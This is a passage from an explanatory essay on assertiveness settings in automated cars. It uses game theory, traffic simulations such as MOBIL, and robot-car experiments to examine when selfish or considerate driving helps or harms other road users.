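Subtracting 5 cos φ from both sides and dividing by 5 leaves cos φ > sin φ, which holds at every angle on the scale below 45°. At 37°, for example, Ruth's car gives Omar's payoff about three quarters of the weight it gives hers, yet it still takes the gap. The gap's value makes no difference because it cancels out. If two hesitating cars would both lose the gap, yielding scores zero and pressing is better at every angle below 90°, since even a very considerate driver would rather one car used the gap than neither.

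If Omar's car presses, pressing scores −15 cos φ − 15 sin φ for Ruth's car, and yielding scores 10 sin φ. Pressing is better only below about −31°, where Omar's loss raises the score enough to justify a clash. Above 45° a car yields whatever the other does, and below −31° it always presses. Between those angles the game is still chicken, and the angle affects how often the car presses.

The table shows the result when both cars have the same angle and neither knows what the other will do. The last column gives the owners' actual payoffs, without the weights.

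| Angle of both cars | Chance that each presses | Encounters that end in a clash | Average payoff for each owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0% | 0% | 5 |
| 20° | 12% | 1.4% | 4.7 |
| 0° | 25% | 6.25% | 3.75 |
| −10° | 36% | 13% | 2.5 |
| −20° | 54% | 29% | −0.7 |
| −45° | 100% | 100% | −15 |

If both owners make their cars slightly more competitive, moving from 0° to −20°, each car becomes roughly twice as likely to press, and clashes become four to five times as common. The losses might be smaller in practice, because Schwarting and colleagues make safety rules a constraint that applies at any angle. Two competitive cars that obey such rules should brake before they hit each other, so a clash would only delay them.

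Schwarting and colleagues also estimated the angles of human drivers from 92 merges in traffic recordings. Merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane. Estimating the angles as they changed reduced the error in predicting the cars' paths by 25% compared with a model that ignored interaction, while modelling the drivers as pure egoists in a game reduced it by only 5%. In one merge, a main-road driver refused to make room, then dropped back to let the other car in, and then closed the gap again. The driver's estimated angle went from egoistic to more prosocial and back within seconds, a much finer adjustment than an owner makes by picking a setting once and leaving it for weeks.

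### How people react to an aggressive automated car

Geary and colleagues tested whether people drive differently when they believe an automated car is aggressive. Eleven people used a keyboard to steer a simulated car along 100 metres of road, starting at 18 km/h. In the first part, they drove either "as if in a rush" or "considerately" next to an automated car that was sometimes aggressive and sometimes passive. When participants drove as if in a rush, they crashed if the automated car was aggressive and consistently ended up in front if it was passive.

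In the second part, the researchers told participants that they had built a model of each person's driving and could make it more or less aggressive. Each participant then made four lane changes. Before each one, the researchers said the automated car would be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than the participant, in random order. The car actually ran the same passive program every time.

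The announcement alone changed who went first. Participants consistently merged behind the car when they believed it was the more aggressive of the two, and ahead of it when they believed it was the less aggressive. Those who merged behind yielded to a car that would have let them in.

This is similar to the roof light that shows a car's setting, and it suggests that a reputation for aggression can help a car even if it's undeserved. If so, owners would have a reason to display a high setting and drive on a low one, at least until other drivers noticed. But the evidence is thin. Eleven people made four lane changes each, for a total of 44 runs, and nobody could get hurt. The participants had also just learned in the first part of the experiment that aggressive cars block them, and they may have guessed what the researchers expected. On a real road, drivers are rarely told clearly how aggressive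 another car is.

In an online survey reported in *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles*, Zhang, Ling and Awad (2023) varied the other vehicle's driving style, whether a human or a machine was driving it, and how rushed the respondent was. Some scenarios were games of chicken, while others were public goods games, in which everyone benefits if people contribute but each person is tempted to let others do it. Respondents who drove aggressively themselves, or were pressed for time, were more likely to choose aggressive actions. The effect of the other vehicle's style depended on the game, and how much it mattered that a machine was driving depended on the respondent's own style. An aggressive setting may therefore lead some drivers to yield and provoke others, though people may act differently on the road than in a survey.

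### The trouble with a car that always yields

The best argument for some assertiveness is that people will exploit a car if they know it always yields. Adam Millard-Ball, a professor of environmental studies, made this argument using a game of chicken between cars and pedestrians. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, he explains that pedestrians on most streets give way even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or not looking. A self-driving car removes that doubt, so a pedestrian can safely step out in front of it as long as it has enough distance to brake.

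Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball thinks could follow from this. Pedestrians could take over city centres, leaving cars to drop their passengers at the edge. Governments could respond with fences and fines for people who step into the road. Or people could keep driving themselves, because a human driver who might not stop gets through town faster. Although the first future would be less convenient for passengers, UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university, presents it partly as a benefit because it could lead to neighbourhoods designed for walking.

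The argument works only if people can tell which cars are automated. Millard-Ball acknowledges this, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. While automated and human-driven cars share the streets, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart still has reason to wait.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* tested whether paid online participants would exploit cautious cars. Each played 20 rounds of the one-lane bridge game, earning 13 cents a round minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. One group of 18 faced a car that always backed off to avoid a collision. About 15% of participants never forced it back. All 16 members of this group who did so once did it again. One explained that the other car was "completely submissive", so there was no reason not to put winning first. Only 32% of the group thought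 their own driving had been fair, so most knew they were taking unfair advantage of the car. They gained little by it, since going first rather than second was worth about two cents in the researchers' simplified version of the game.

A second group of 37 faced a car that retaliated. If a participant pushed in, the car took the bridge first in the next round and crept across, honking, until the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. Of the 31 people who pushed in at least once, 14 never did it again. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0016), though the honking may explain part of it. In earlier trials without honking, participants didn't understand why the car was blocking them.

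The retaliating car followed the right-of-way rules with anyone who did the same, and returned to them as soon as the participant did, so it wasn't simply more assertive. This strategy only works if the same two parties meet again and the car recognises the person who pushed in. On a public road they may never meet again, and a car that blocks a bridge for 18 seconds to punish one driver also blocks everyone behind that driver.

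A car can avoid exploitation without pressing every time. With the payoffs used above, a driver who expects the other car to press more than one time in four does better by yielding. The argument therefore supports making cars firm enough that nobody can count on them to give way, but not offering a top setting that almost never gives way. It also doesn't show that users should choose the setting.

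Other machines could soon exploit gentle driving too. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) simulates a merging car that speeds up to test how other drivers respond. In one run, the nearest main-road car accelerated half a second later to shut it out. The merging car raised its estimate of that driver's aggressiveness and merged ahead of a gentler driver further back. When the nearest driver was gentle instead, the merging car cut in ahead of that driver.

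Other cars can infer a car's assertiveness setting from how it moves, even if the setting appears only on that car's own touchscreen. More cars may then merge in front of a car with a gentle setting than if they couldn't detect it. An owner whose car loses a gap this way has a reason to turn the setting up, even if they had no wish to compete at first.

### When a higher setting pays

Hang and colleagues' tests show both the gain and the danger. Three automated cars approached a junction without traffic lights, all turning left. The researchers changed the cars' κ and recorded the shortest time to collision, which for crossing paths they define as the difference between the times at which two cars would reach the crossing point. These figures are for the first two cars when one is the leader:

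| κ of car 1 | κ of car 2 | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 46.58 s |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.82 s |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.43 s |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 s |

Raising car 1's aggressiveness from 0.5 to 0.8 made it noticeably faster and hardly changed the speeds of the other two cars. Hang and colleagues conclude that time to collision falls as aggressiveness rises, but in this case it rose from 3.82 to 5.43 seconds, possibly because car 1 was out of the way sooner. The change benefited car 1's owner without clearly harming anyone else. Once car 2 was set to 0.9 as well, both cars went fast and the time to collision fell to less than a second. Each row comes from a single set of starting positions, so the figures may not carry over to other junctions.

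Geary and colleagues calculated how often two cars' settings would conflict in their lane-change game, where each car gives the other driver's payoff a weight between 0 and 1. If both weights are below 0.5, each program plans to go first whenever it treats its own car as the leader. If both are above 0.5, each plans to let the other go. The programs agree on an order without knowing who leads only if one weight is below 0.5 and the other is above it. With weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of all pairs conflict. If 90% of owners chose a weight below 0.5, 82% of pairs would conflict, with both cars planning to go first in 81% of pairs and both planning to wait in 1%.

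Geary and colleagues propose reducing such conflicts by having each car take account of the other's weight as well as its own. This lowers the share from 50% to about 39% when weights are evenly spread. But each car must then know the other's weight, and an owner might gain by having the car report a more selfish weight than it uses.

The distance between the cars also matters. In Ji and Levinson's simulations, a merging car that started less than about 19 metres from the other faced an unpredictable contest with high expected costs. Between about 19 and 23 metres, it did better by driving selfishly, but the two cars' combined costs were higher than if they had cooperated. Beyond about 23 metres, the selfish choice was also best for the two cars combined. A higher assertiveness setting would therefore benefit its owner while making someone else worse off mainly within that narrow band. The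 largest loss from selfish driving was about a third of a cent per encounter, but this figure depends heavily on how the researchers scaled the cost of a crash, and it excludes costs to the cars behind.

Yoo and Langari measured part of the disturbance to other traffic by recording how much speed the main-road car lost and how far it moved sideways. When that car was very cautious, a normal merging car disturbed it least, while a very aggressive or very cautious one made it slow down or change lanes more. An aggressive main-road car usually forced the merging car to slow down and find another gap, which was easy because Yoo and Langari excluded dense traffic. In a queue of closely spaced cars, the next gap may be in front of another aggressive driver.

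## Traffic simulations with many cars of different driving styles

A setting that helps one car merge can still slow traffic, because the cars behind have to react. Researchers study this by simulating many cars at once, each with a rule for when to change lanes. One such rule, MOBIL, includes a number that works as an assertiveness setting.

### The politeness factor

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing designed MOBIL, which stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", and describe it in *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008). The rule compares accelerations before and after a possible lane change. It counts the car that wants to move, the car that would end up behind it (the new follower) and the car behind it now (the old follower). The car moves if

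own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

The *politeness factor* p is the weight the car gives to the other two drivers' gains. At p = 0 it ignores them, and at p = 1 they count as much as its own. The threshold stops the car from changing lanes for a trivial advantage.

Suppose a lane change would raise the acceleration of Ruth's car by 0.4 metres per second squared (m/s²), lower the new follower's by 0.9 and raise the old follower's by 0.1. Her car changes lanes if its own gain plus p times the followers' combined change exceeds a threshold of 0.1. At p = 0 only the 0.4 counts, so the car changes lanes. At p = 0.5 the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.9 + 0.1) = 0, so it stays. The car changes lanes at any p below 0.375, even though this lowers the three cars' combined acceleration by 0.4 m/s².

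MOBIL also has a separate safety limit, which forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than about 4 m/s². In the example, a new follower that had been holding a steady speed would brake at only 0.9 m/s², so the lane change is allowed. If the follower had to brake at 5 m/s², Ruth's car would stay in its lane, whatever the value of p and however much it stood to gain.

The politeness factor, p, can't override that limit, but the car's programmer can loosen it. In the simulator used in *StylePredict* (2020), a study of how to infer driving style from a car's path, conservative cars have p = 0.5 and a limit of 3 m/s². Aggressive cars have p = 0 and a limit of 9 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. They are therefore allowed to cut in even when the driver behind has to make an emergency stop. A control that changed only p would be much milder than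 one that changed both p and the limit.

Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, note that most other lane-changing models are equivalent to setting the politeness factor p to 0. Many simulations meant to represent ordinary traffic may therefore be made up largely of selfish drivers.

### When harder driving helps the road

MOBIL covers only lane changes. For speeding up and slowing down, Kesting and colleagues use another rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, and they suggest these values for three kinds of driver:

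| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 100 km/h | 120 km/h | 140 km/h |
| Time gap to the car ahead | 1.8 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Distance when stopped | 4 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |

Some of the aggressive values are good for traffic. The time gap largely determines how many cars a lane can carry. At 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, an aggressive driver wants 26 metres of road (5 for the car, 1 for the minimum distance and 20 for the time gap), while a timid driver wants 45 metres.

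*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) measured this effect in a simulated line of 100 automated cars. The study gave each car a time gap of 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds and varied the share of cars with each gap.

| Share of cars at each time gap | Most cars the lane can carry per hour |
|---|---|
| 60% at 1 s, 20% at 1.5 s, 20% at 2 s | 1,773 |
| 20% at 1 s, 60% at 1.5 s, 20% at 2 s | 1,683 |
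| About a third at each | 1,632 |
| 20% at 1 s, 20% at 1.5 s, 60% at 2 s | 1,508 |

The simulated lane carries about 18% more cars when most of them keep the shortest gap than when most keep the longest. But the simulation has only one lane, with no merging or overtaking, so following closely doesn't disadvantage other drivers. On a real motorway, a driver who keeps a one-second gap can prevent another from merging from the ramp.

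Treiber and Kesting report that "agile" drivers, who accelerate hard, also help traffic by damping the waves of braking in a jam and helping it dissolve. Drivers who brake at the last moment, another aggressive trait in the table, make traffic less stable. Differences in desired speed can also make traffic break down. In Treiber and Kesting's simulation of a lane closure, traffic breaks down at the default settings but keeps flowing under a limit of 80 km/h, because cars moving at similar speeds can change lanes more easily.

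A single control that runs from timid to aggressive changes braking, acceleration and following distance together. Moderate assertiveness can improve traffic flow, depending on which part of the car's behaviour becomes more assertive and where. Treiber and Kesting simulated cars that adjust their own style to the traffic. These cars brake early when they approach a jam, close up and accelerate harder at a bottleneck, and follow closely as they leave the jam. Each additional 1% of cars driving this way raised the road's capacity by about 0.3% and, in the jam they simulated, cut the longest travel times by about 4%. These cars are assertive only where that helps traffic, whereas an owner who picks an aggressive profile also gets late braking.

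An aggressive driver can also get more room from polite ones. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes how a "pushy" driver can induce a slower car ahead to move over. This works because the polite car's sum includes the old follower's gain. Suppose a car with p = 0.25 is driving at 100 km/h on an otherwise empty road and would lose 0.1 m/s² by moving over. With the values in the table, a normal driver stuck behind it would gain 0.72 m/s² and an aggressive one 1.48 m/s², since the aggressive driver wants to go faster and accelerates harder. The polite car's sum is 0.08 with the normal driver behind it, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so it stays. With the aggressive driver the sum is 0.27, so it moves. If real cars used this rule, owners would get more room from polite cars by raising their own car's desired speed.

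### How one lane change can slow everyone behind it

*Agents for Traffic Simulation* describes how a jam can grow from a single lane change on a busy ring road. A car moves over and leaves the car behind it with too small a gap, so that driver brakes to restore the distance. Each driver further back reacts a little late and has to brake slightly harder than the one ahead, until some cars stop completely. This stop-and-go wave travels backwards through the traffic at about 15 km/h. On the A9 motorway near Munich, single waves have travelled more than 10 km.

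The car that sets off the breakdown escapes it. Treiber and Kesting mark this car in a different colour in their simulator and point out that its driver probably never learns of the jam, which takes several minutes to develop. An owner who judges a setting by their own trips would therefore miss most of the harm it does. MOBIL also leaves out most of this harm, because even at p = 1 the rule counts only the effects on the two nearest followers.

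Overtaking can cause a similar loss. Simão and Wardil (2020), in *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers*, simulated a single-lane ring divided into cells, each of which holds one car or none. Cars move up to five cells per step and slow down to avoid the car ahead. Some drivers never overtake. The others jump ahead of slower cars whenever they can land safely in front, using an opposite lane that the model treats as empty. If no car ever slows down at random, the flow formulas in the paper give these average speeds, in cells per step:

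| Share of cells occupied | Nobody overtakes | Everyone overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 17% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 33% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Overtaking makes no difference on a nearly empty road, because every car already drives at top speed, or on a very full one, because there are no gaps to move into. At densities in between, it slows everyone. Average speed falls the most, by 30%, when about one cell in six is occupied, just before congestion would set in without overtaking. Simão and Wardil trace the slowdown to overtaking cars braking abruptly as they return to their lane. They also found the slowdown in a more realistic model.

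The loss appeared near the onset of congestion if random braking was rare. Under other conditions, overtaking raised the road's capacity and shortened trips. Whether a more assertive car helps or harms other cars can therefore depend on how full the road is, which an owner can't know when choosing a profile in advance.

### Selfish and considerate cars at a busy merge

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car trying to join a motorway that carried 4 automated and 20 human-driven cars. They trained the automated cars by trial and error, and used the angle of social value orientation to set how much weight each one gave to the other cars' results. The simulated human drivers followed MOBIL, with the sine of the driver's angle in place of p. No car could stop, so the joining car hit a barrier at the end of the ramp if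 it failed to merge.

When all four automated cars were egoistic, a human-driven car failed to merge in most runs. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) deals with the same problem and explains why. If no automated car makes room, the merging driver has to cut in front of a human without knowing whether that person will slow down. Toghi and colleagues also tested whether one considerate car was enough:

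| Considerate automated cars | Failed merges | Runs with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

On these figures, a single owner who chose a gentle setting would achieve little. But Toghi and colleagues designed merges that no single car could make possible, so the result doesn't show how often one considerate driver is enough on an ordinary road. They also made the reward for a successful merge about ten times as large as the other rewards, so the considerate cars were trained largely to let the merging car in.

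The best results came from an angle between complete selfishness and selflessness. When the automated cars were considerate, both they and the human-driven cars travelled further on average than when the automated cars were selfish, even though one automated car had to slow down to open the gap. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but comparing one considerate car with four doesn't establish that it is one. The researchers would have to make three cars considerate and one selfish, and check whether the selfish car travelled further than it would by cooperating.

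The crash figures also need careful interpretation because most of the crashes were cars hitting the barrier. Simulated crashes are rare and unreliable, so researchers often count near misses instead, such as moments when the time to a collision falls below some limit. But *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding Attack in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) explains that researchers haven't agreed on the limit and that the ratio of near misses to crashes isn't constant. If aggressive cars double the near misses in a simulation, that doesn't imply twice as many crashes.

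### How costly selfish driving can be at worst

The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 2 means that when each car minimizes its own cost, the total can be twice as high as necessary. In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) prove upper limits on this ratio for urban driving.

They divide the road into small cells and time into short steps. Each car's path uses certain cells at certain moments, and also the surrounding cells, usually with a smaller penalty. Each car's penalty grows with the number of cars using a cell at once, which represents the danger of driving close together. Each car also has penalties that depend only on its own path, such as those for travel time and harsh acceleration.

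The proof starts from an equilibrium, where no car can lower its cost by switching alone to the path it would take in the best overall arrangement. Such a switch adds at most one car to any cell, which limits how costly the alternative path can be. Adding up these limits over all the cars gives a limit on the total cost. If the cost in a cell rises in proportion to the number of cars using it, the result simplifies to

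price of anarchy ≤ (5 + 3α) / (2 + 3α)

Here α is the smallest ratio of personal cost to closeness cost for any car, either at an equilibrium or in the best arrangement. If personal costs are negligible, α is 0 and the limit is 2.5. If each car's personal cost is at least as large as its closeness cost, the limit is 1.6. As α grows, the limit approaches 1 because the cars hardly affect one another. The limit is much weaker if crowding matters more, reaching about 9.6 when the cost rises with the square of the number of cars and α is 0.

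These limits hold only if each car commits to its whole path at the start and never reacts to the others. To study cars that do react, Zanardi and colleagues trained two to four simulated cars at a junction and at a merge. The worst equilibrium they found was between 1.16 and 1.41 times as bad as the best joint driving. The true ratios could be higher, since the team could find only some of the equilibria.

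That result is fairly reassuring about self-interested cars, but less so about adjustable ones. The theorem takes each car's costs as given. If Omar sets his car to give closeness less weight than he does, the limit applies to the costs in its program, not the costs he bears. Zanardi and colleagues also define the ratio only for equilibria in which each car picks one path with certainty. In the game of chicken, one car always yields in such an equilibrium, so the ratio leaves out the clashes that happen when neither owner knows the other's setting.

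### Drivers who can change their style

In many simulations, the researcher decides how many cars are aggressive. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2026) tests an automated car in traffic with 20%, 60% or 10% aggressive drivers. Kumar and colleagues also assign the driving styles, as do Toghi and colleagues. These experiments can show what a road full of aggressive cars would be like, but not whether owners would make their cars that aggressive, because no driver in them turns a setting up.

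Simão and Wardil assign driving styles too, but they also compare how overtakers and other drivers fare as the share of each changes. They conclude that overtakers gain at the expense of the rest. A driver therefore has a reason to start overtaking even when everyone would be better off if nobody did. This is the incentive behind an arms race, though drivers in the model never switch styles in response to it.

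*Imitation dynamics in a game of traffic* (2013) models drivers who change their style. Cars meet at crossings and lose time depending on how each driver behaves. Cooperative drivers averaged higher speeds than uncooperative ones, even in dense traffic and whichever group was in the majority. But drivers copied the behaviour they thought they saw at crossings, whether or not it shortened trips, so bad driving could spread without benefiting anyone who adopted it. Because adopters gain nothing, showing car owners their own trip times might be enough to stop the spread. A fixed core of law-abiding drivers also raised speeds for the whole system. A robotaxi fleet with one moderate style might have a similar effect, though the model wasn't built to test that.

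Researchers usually assume the payoffs in such models. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, instead estimated them from 7,636 lane changes that Waymo's cars recorded in several American cities. They classified the car changing lanes and the car behind it as cooperative or uncooperative, then estimated what each driver gained from either behaviour. Self-interest conflicted with cooperation in about 4% of cases for the driver changing lanes and 11% for the driver behind.

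Most of these conflicts were prisoner's dilemmas or *stag hunts*, in which cooperating is best if the other driver cooperates but risky if they don't. Chicken was rare, which counts against using it as the standard model of a lane change. Its rarity may be partly due to the sample, which includes only completed lane changes. This excludes encounters in which one driver closed the gap and made the other give up, where chicken seems most likely.

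Chung and colleagues then used the estimated payoffs to simulate drivers who meet repeatedly and adapt. Cooperation increased over time whatever the share of automated cars, the opposite of an arms race. They warn that the Waymo data contain inaccuracies and present the study as a demonstration of a method. Their payoffs also describe single lane changes, which last a few seconds. An owner choosing between Standard and Mad Max would compare whole journeys, and small advantages at fifty lane changes could together affect that choice more than any single one.

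## An experiment with remote-controlled cars that steer out of collisions

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied how people drive once a machine removes the danger of a crash. In their experiment, 300 people drove small robot cars over the internet for money. Simulated drivers can't show how people would behave in this situation, because they follow rules that a researcher has written.

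The researchers divided the participants into 150 pairs, and each pair played ten rounds together. The two drivers' cars, each about 6.5 cm long, started at opposite ends of a one-lane road in a model landscape, and each driver watched the road through a camera on the car. A car that left the road lost 75% of its speed. In each round, a driver's bonus started at $1.50 and fell by 5 cents a second, and anyone who crashed or took more than 30 seconds earned nothing.

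The cars came in four versions:

- In manual driving, the car warned its driver when it got close to the other car, and the driver had to do the rest.
- With automatic braking, the car also stopped once, at a fixed distance from the other car.
- With automatic steering, a car whose driver kept going after the warning swerved off the road at the last moment. The two cars swerved in opposite directions, so they missed each other.
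- With both systems, the car stopped once. If the driver still moved closer, it slowed down by 75% and swerved.

Both drivers in a pair had the same version and knew it. Half the pairs could send each other two fixed messages while driving, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", in place of a wave or a flash of the headlights.

### How automatic steering changes the game

Suppose that Ruth and Omar are the two drivers. Each earns b for driving straight to the goal on a clear road, and leaving the road by choice costs c. With b = 10 and c = 4, manual driving gives these payoffs, with Ruth's first:

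| | Omar swerves | Omar goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth swerves** | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| **Ruth goes straight** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken. It differs a little from the merge because when both drivers yield, they leave the road and nobody uses it, instead of sharing a prize.

With automatic steering, two drivers who go straight no longer crash, because their cars swerve for them at a cost Shirado and colleagues call c\*. This can be lower than the cost of a voluntary swerve, since the car leaves the road later and the driver has less to do. If c\* is 3, the bottom right-hand cell changes from 0, 0 to 7, 7. Ruth now does better by going straight whether Omar swerves (10 against 6) or goes straight (7 against 6), and the same is true for Omar. Going straight is better for any c\* below c, and no worse than swerving if the two costs are equal.

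Shirado and colleagues describe the new game as a prisoner's dilemma, but it differs slightly from the standard one because two drivers who both go straight get 7 each, more than the 6 they would get by both swerving. By going straight, they give up the chance to take turns. If Ruth swerves in one round and Omar in the next, each averages (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. In general, each driver averages b − c/2 per round by taking turns and gets b − c\* when both go straight, so there is a dilemma only if c\* is more than half of c. If the automatic swerve reduced each driver's payoff by only 1, both would get 9 by going straight and would lose nothing by not taking turns.

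In the version with both braking and steering, an automatic swerve gives the driver a lower payoff than a voluntary one. If c\* is 5, a driver facing someone who goes straight gets 5 for going straight and 6 for swerving, so the game is chicken again, but without the crash.

### What the drivers did

The table shows how often exactly one car gave way, and how often this was part of a pattern of drivers taking turns.

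| | One car gave way, no messages | Turn-taking, no messages | Turn-taking, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | Similar to braking alone | 5.3% | 5.3% |

When people drove manually and couldn't send messages, the cars crashed in 10.7% of rounds. Both cars left the road in more than half of rounds, so too much caution was a more common failure than too little. Automatic braking led more drivers to give way but didn't significantly reduce crashes. Automatic steering did reduce them, though a driver could still hit the other car from the side when returning to the road.

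To take turns, one driver has to give way first, with no guarantee of getting anything in return, and the other has to repay the favour later. Giving way first worked best when a driver swerved slowly and from a distance, because the other driver then had time to see that the road was free. With automatic steering, people drove faster and stayed on the road for longer. Even when one of them swerved first, it was usually too late for the other to benefit.

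Messages helped with the second step. But drivers with automatic steering sent at least one message only 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% in manual driving, and many of their messages appeared after the cars had passed each other.

The researchers also scored each drive by its social value orientation angle, where 0° is purely selfish. The share of drives within 2.5° of zero rose from 13.6% in manual driving to 79.3% with automatic steering. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, which gave drivers no credit for clearing the road when the car swerved by itself. Someone who would have yielded to prevent a crash could therefore score the same as someone who didn't care. The figure reflects how people drove under the new payoffs and is weak evidence that their attitudes to other people changed.

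### Who lost by it

Nobody appears to have lost money because of automatic steering. Drivers who had it reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner than manual drivers on average and earned 12.5 cents more per round. They also earned more than pairs who took turns. This would follow from the payoff table if an automatic swerve cost less than half as much as a voluntary one, although the turn-takers may also have lost money by driving slowly. In an arms race, the drivers with automatic steering could have earned more by holding back, but their earnings suggest they could not.

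Among pairs who could send messages, drivers earned an average of 55.8 cents a round with manual steering and 65.4 cents with automatic steering. Shirado and colleagues describe the difference, 14.7% of the higher figure, as a surcharge that manual drivers paid for the opportunity to reciprocate. But nobody offered those drivers automatic steering, so it's unclear whether they would have chosen to pay it. People did value something besides money, since they were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver had given way to them, regardless of what they earned.

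The cars with both systems had the longest delays. Their drivers knew they couldn't crash head-on, so more of them kept going straight, and the forced stop and slow swerve then made them later than manual drivers. This fits the hawk-dove model, in which more people refuse to yield when a clash does less harm.

These cars also test whether the payoffs alone explain how people drove. Drivers again had a reason to yield, and they did, but being able to send messages did not increase turn-taking. Messages had made turn-taking more than four times as common in manual driving and with automatic braking. In the slides *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado (2025) calls this loss of willingness to coordinate "AI-powered individualism". One proposed reason is that people stop seeing the road as a shared problem once a machine prevents the crash. That is possible, but the comparison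 is based on 15 pairs with messages and 15 without. A simpler explanation is that failing to coordinate now meant losing a few seconds instead of the whole bonus, so drivers had less reason to make the effort.

### After the assistance was switched off

In a supplementary experiment, the researchers changed the cars of 30 of the 150 pairs after the fifth round. When they switched automatic steering on, drivers quickly began to swerve later, drive faster and send fewer messages, and it became much rarer for only one car to give way.

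When the researchers switched off the steering assistance, drivers had to avoid crashes themselves again, but their behaviour hardly changed. One car gave way no more often than expected if the assistance had stayed on (p = 0.826). Shirado and colleagues conclude that the social effects of assistance can outlast it. But 15 pairs and five rounds after the change are too few to distinguish a lasting effect from a slow recovery.

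Earlier work suggests that five or ten rounds are very few for learning to take turns. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a motorway and a side road. If both took the motorway, each got 0 points. If only one did, that person got 300 and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200. The motorway was the better choice whatever the other person did, just as going straight is with automatic steering, but two people who took turns on it averaged 100 points each.

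In games of about 300 rounds, 17 of the 24 pairs settled into lasting turn-taking. Most players still averaged close to zero during the first 50 rounds, and one pair that Helbing and colleagues present as typical needed about 220 rounds. The players also had a hint in their instructions, which mentioned that varying their decisions could bring everyone 100 points a round. People can therefore learn to take turns even when pressing is always the better choice in a single round, but they may need far more practice than Shirado's drivers had.

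More players make this harder. Helbing and colleagues calculate the average number of rounds before the players first happen to swap places in a coordinated way. If each player changes choice in a share r of rounds, the average is 2/r² rounds for two players and 8/(3r⁴) for four. At r = 0.2, that is 50 rounds for two players and about 1,670 for four. Drivers on a busy road may never meet the same car twice, so they are more likely to take turns by following a general custom, such as merging one car at a time, than by working it out with each other.

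### Real cars and virtual cars

A second study repeated the game with virtual cars. Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, compared 60 pairs who drove robot cars with 60 pairs who drove similar cars in a computer-generated landscape, 240 people in all. Half the pairs in each group had automatic steering, and half could send messages. These are the results without automatic steering:

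| | Rounds with a crash | Turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual cars, no messages | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Robot cars, no messages | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Virtual cars, with messages | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Robot cars, with messages | 10.7% | 24.7% |

People crashed less often when they knew the cars were real, and in that case messages did more to help them take turns. With automatic steering, crashes became rare and nobody took turns in either setting. One driver with automatic steering said, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver". Several people who drove real cars without automatic steering described the game as a problem the two drivers were solving together.

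In the 2025 study's statistical model, the gain from automatic steering was $1.23 over ten rounds, slightly more than the $1.03 gain from driving real cars instead of virtual ones. People with automatic steering were also more satisfied with their own driving.

The robot-car half of the 2025 study may reuse data from the 2023 experiment. It has the same four conditions and the same number of pairs as part of that experiment, and its turn-taking figures are almost identical. Its model's implied earnings for pairs with messages also match the 2023 averages to within about a tenth of a cent per round. If the data overlap, the 2025 study adds 60 virtual pairs but does not independently confirm the result with robot cars.

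### Safety features and the reasons to yield

Automatic steering differs from an assertiveness setting. It made the cars more yielding, since they left the road whenever a collision was close, but the drivers became more assertive. The researchers also assigned the assistance, so neither study can show who would choose it, or whether one driver choosing it would lead others to do the same.

Fear of a crash is probably the strongest selfish reason to choose a gentle setting. A carmaker that improves collision avoidance weakens that reason without changing the menu, and an owner who used to find Hurry alarming may then try Mad Max. The remaining harm from pressing is mostly lost time, much of it other drivers'. The two studies support the first part of this argument, that people press harder when they can't crash. But a driver who crashed could lose only that round's bonus, which was at most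 $1.50. People in a real car may hold back because they dislike near misses or don't fully trust the system.

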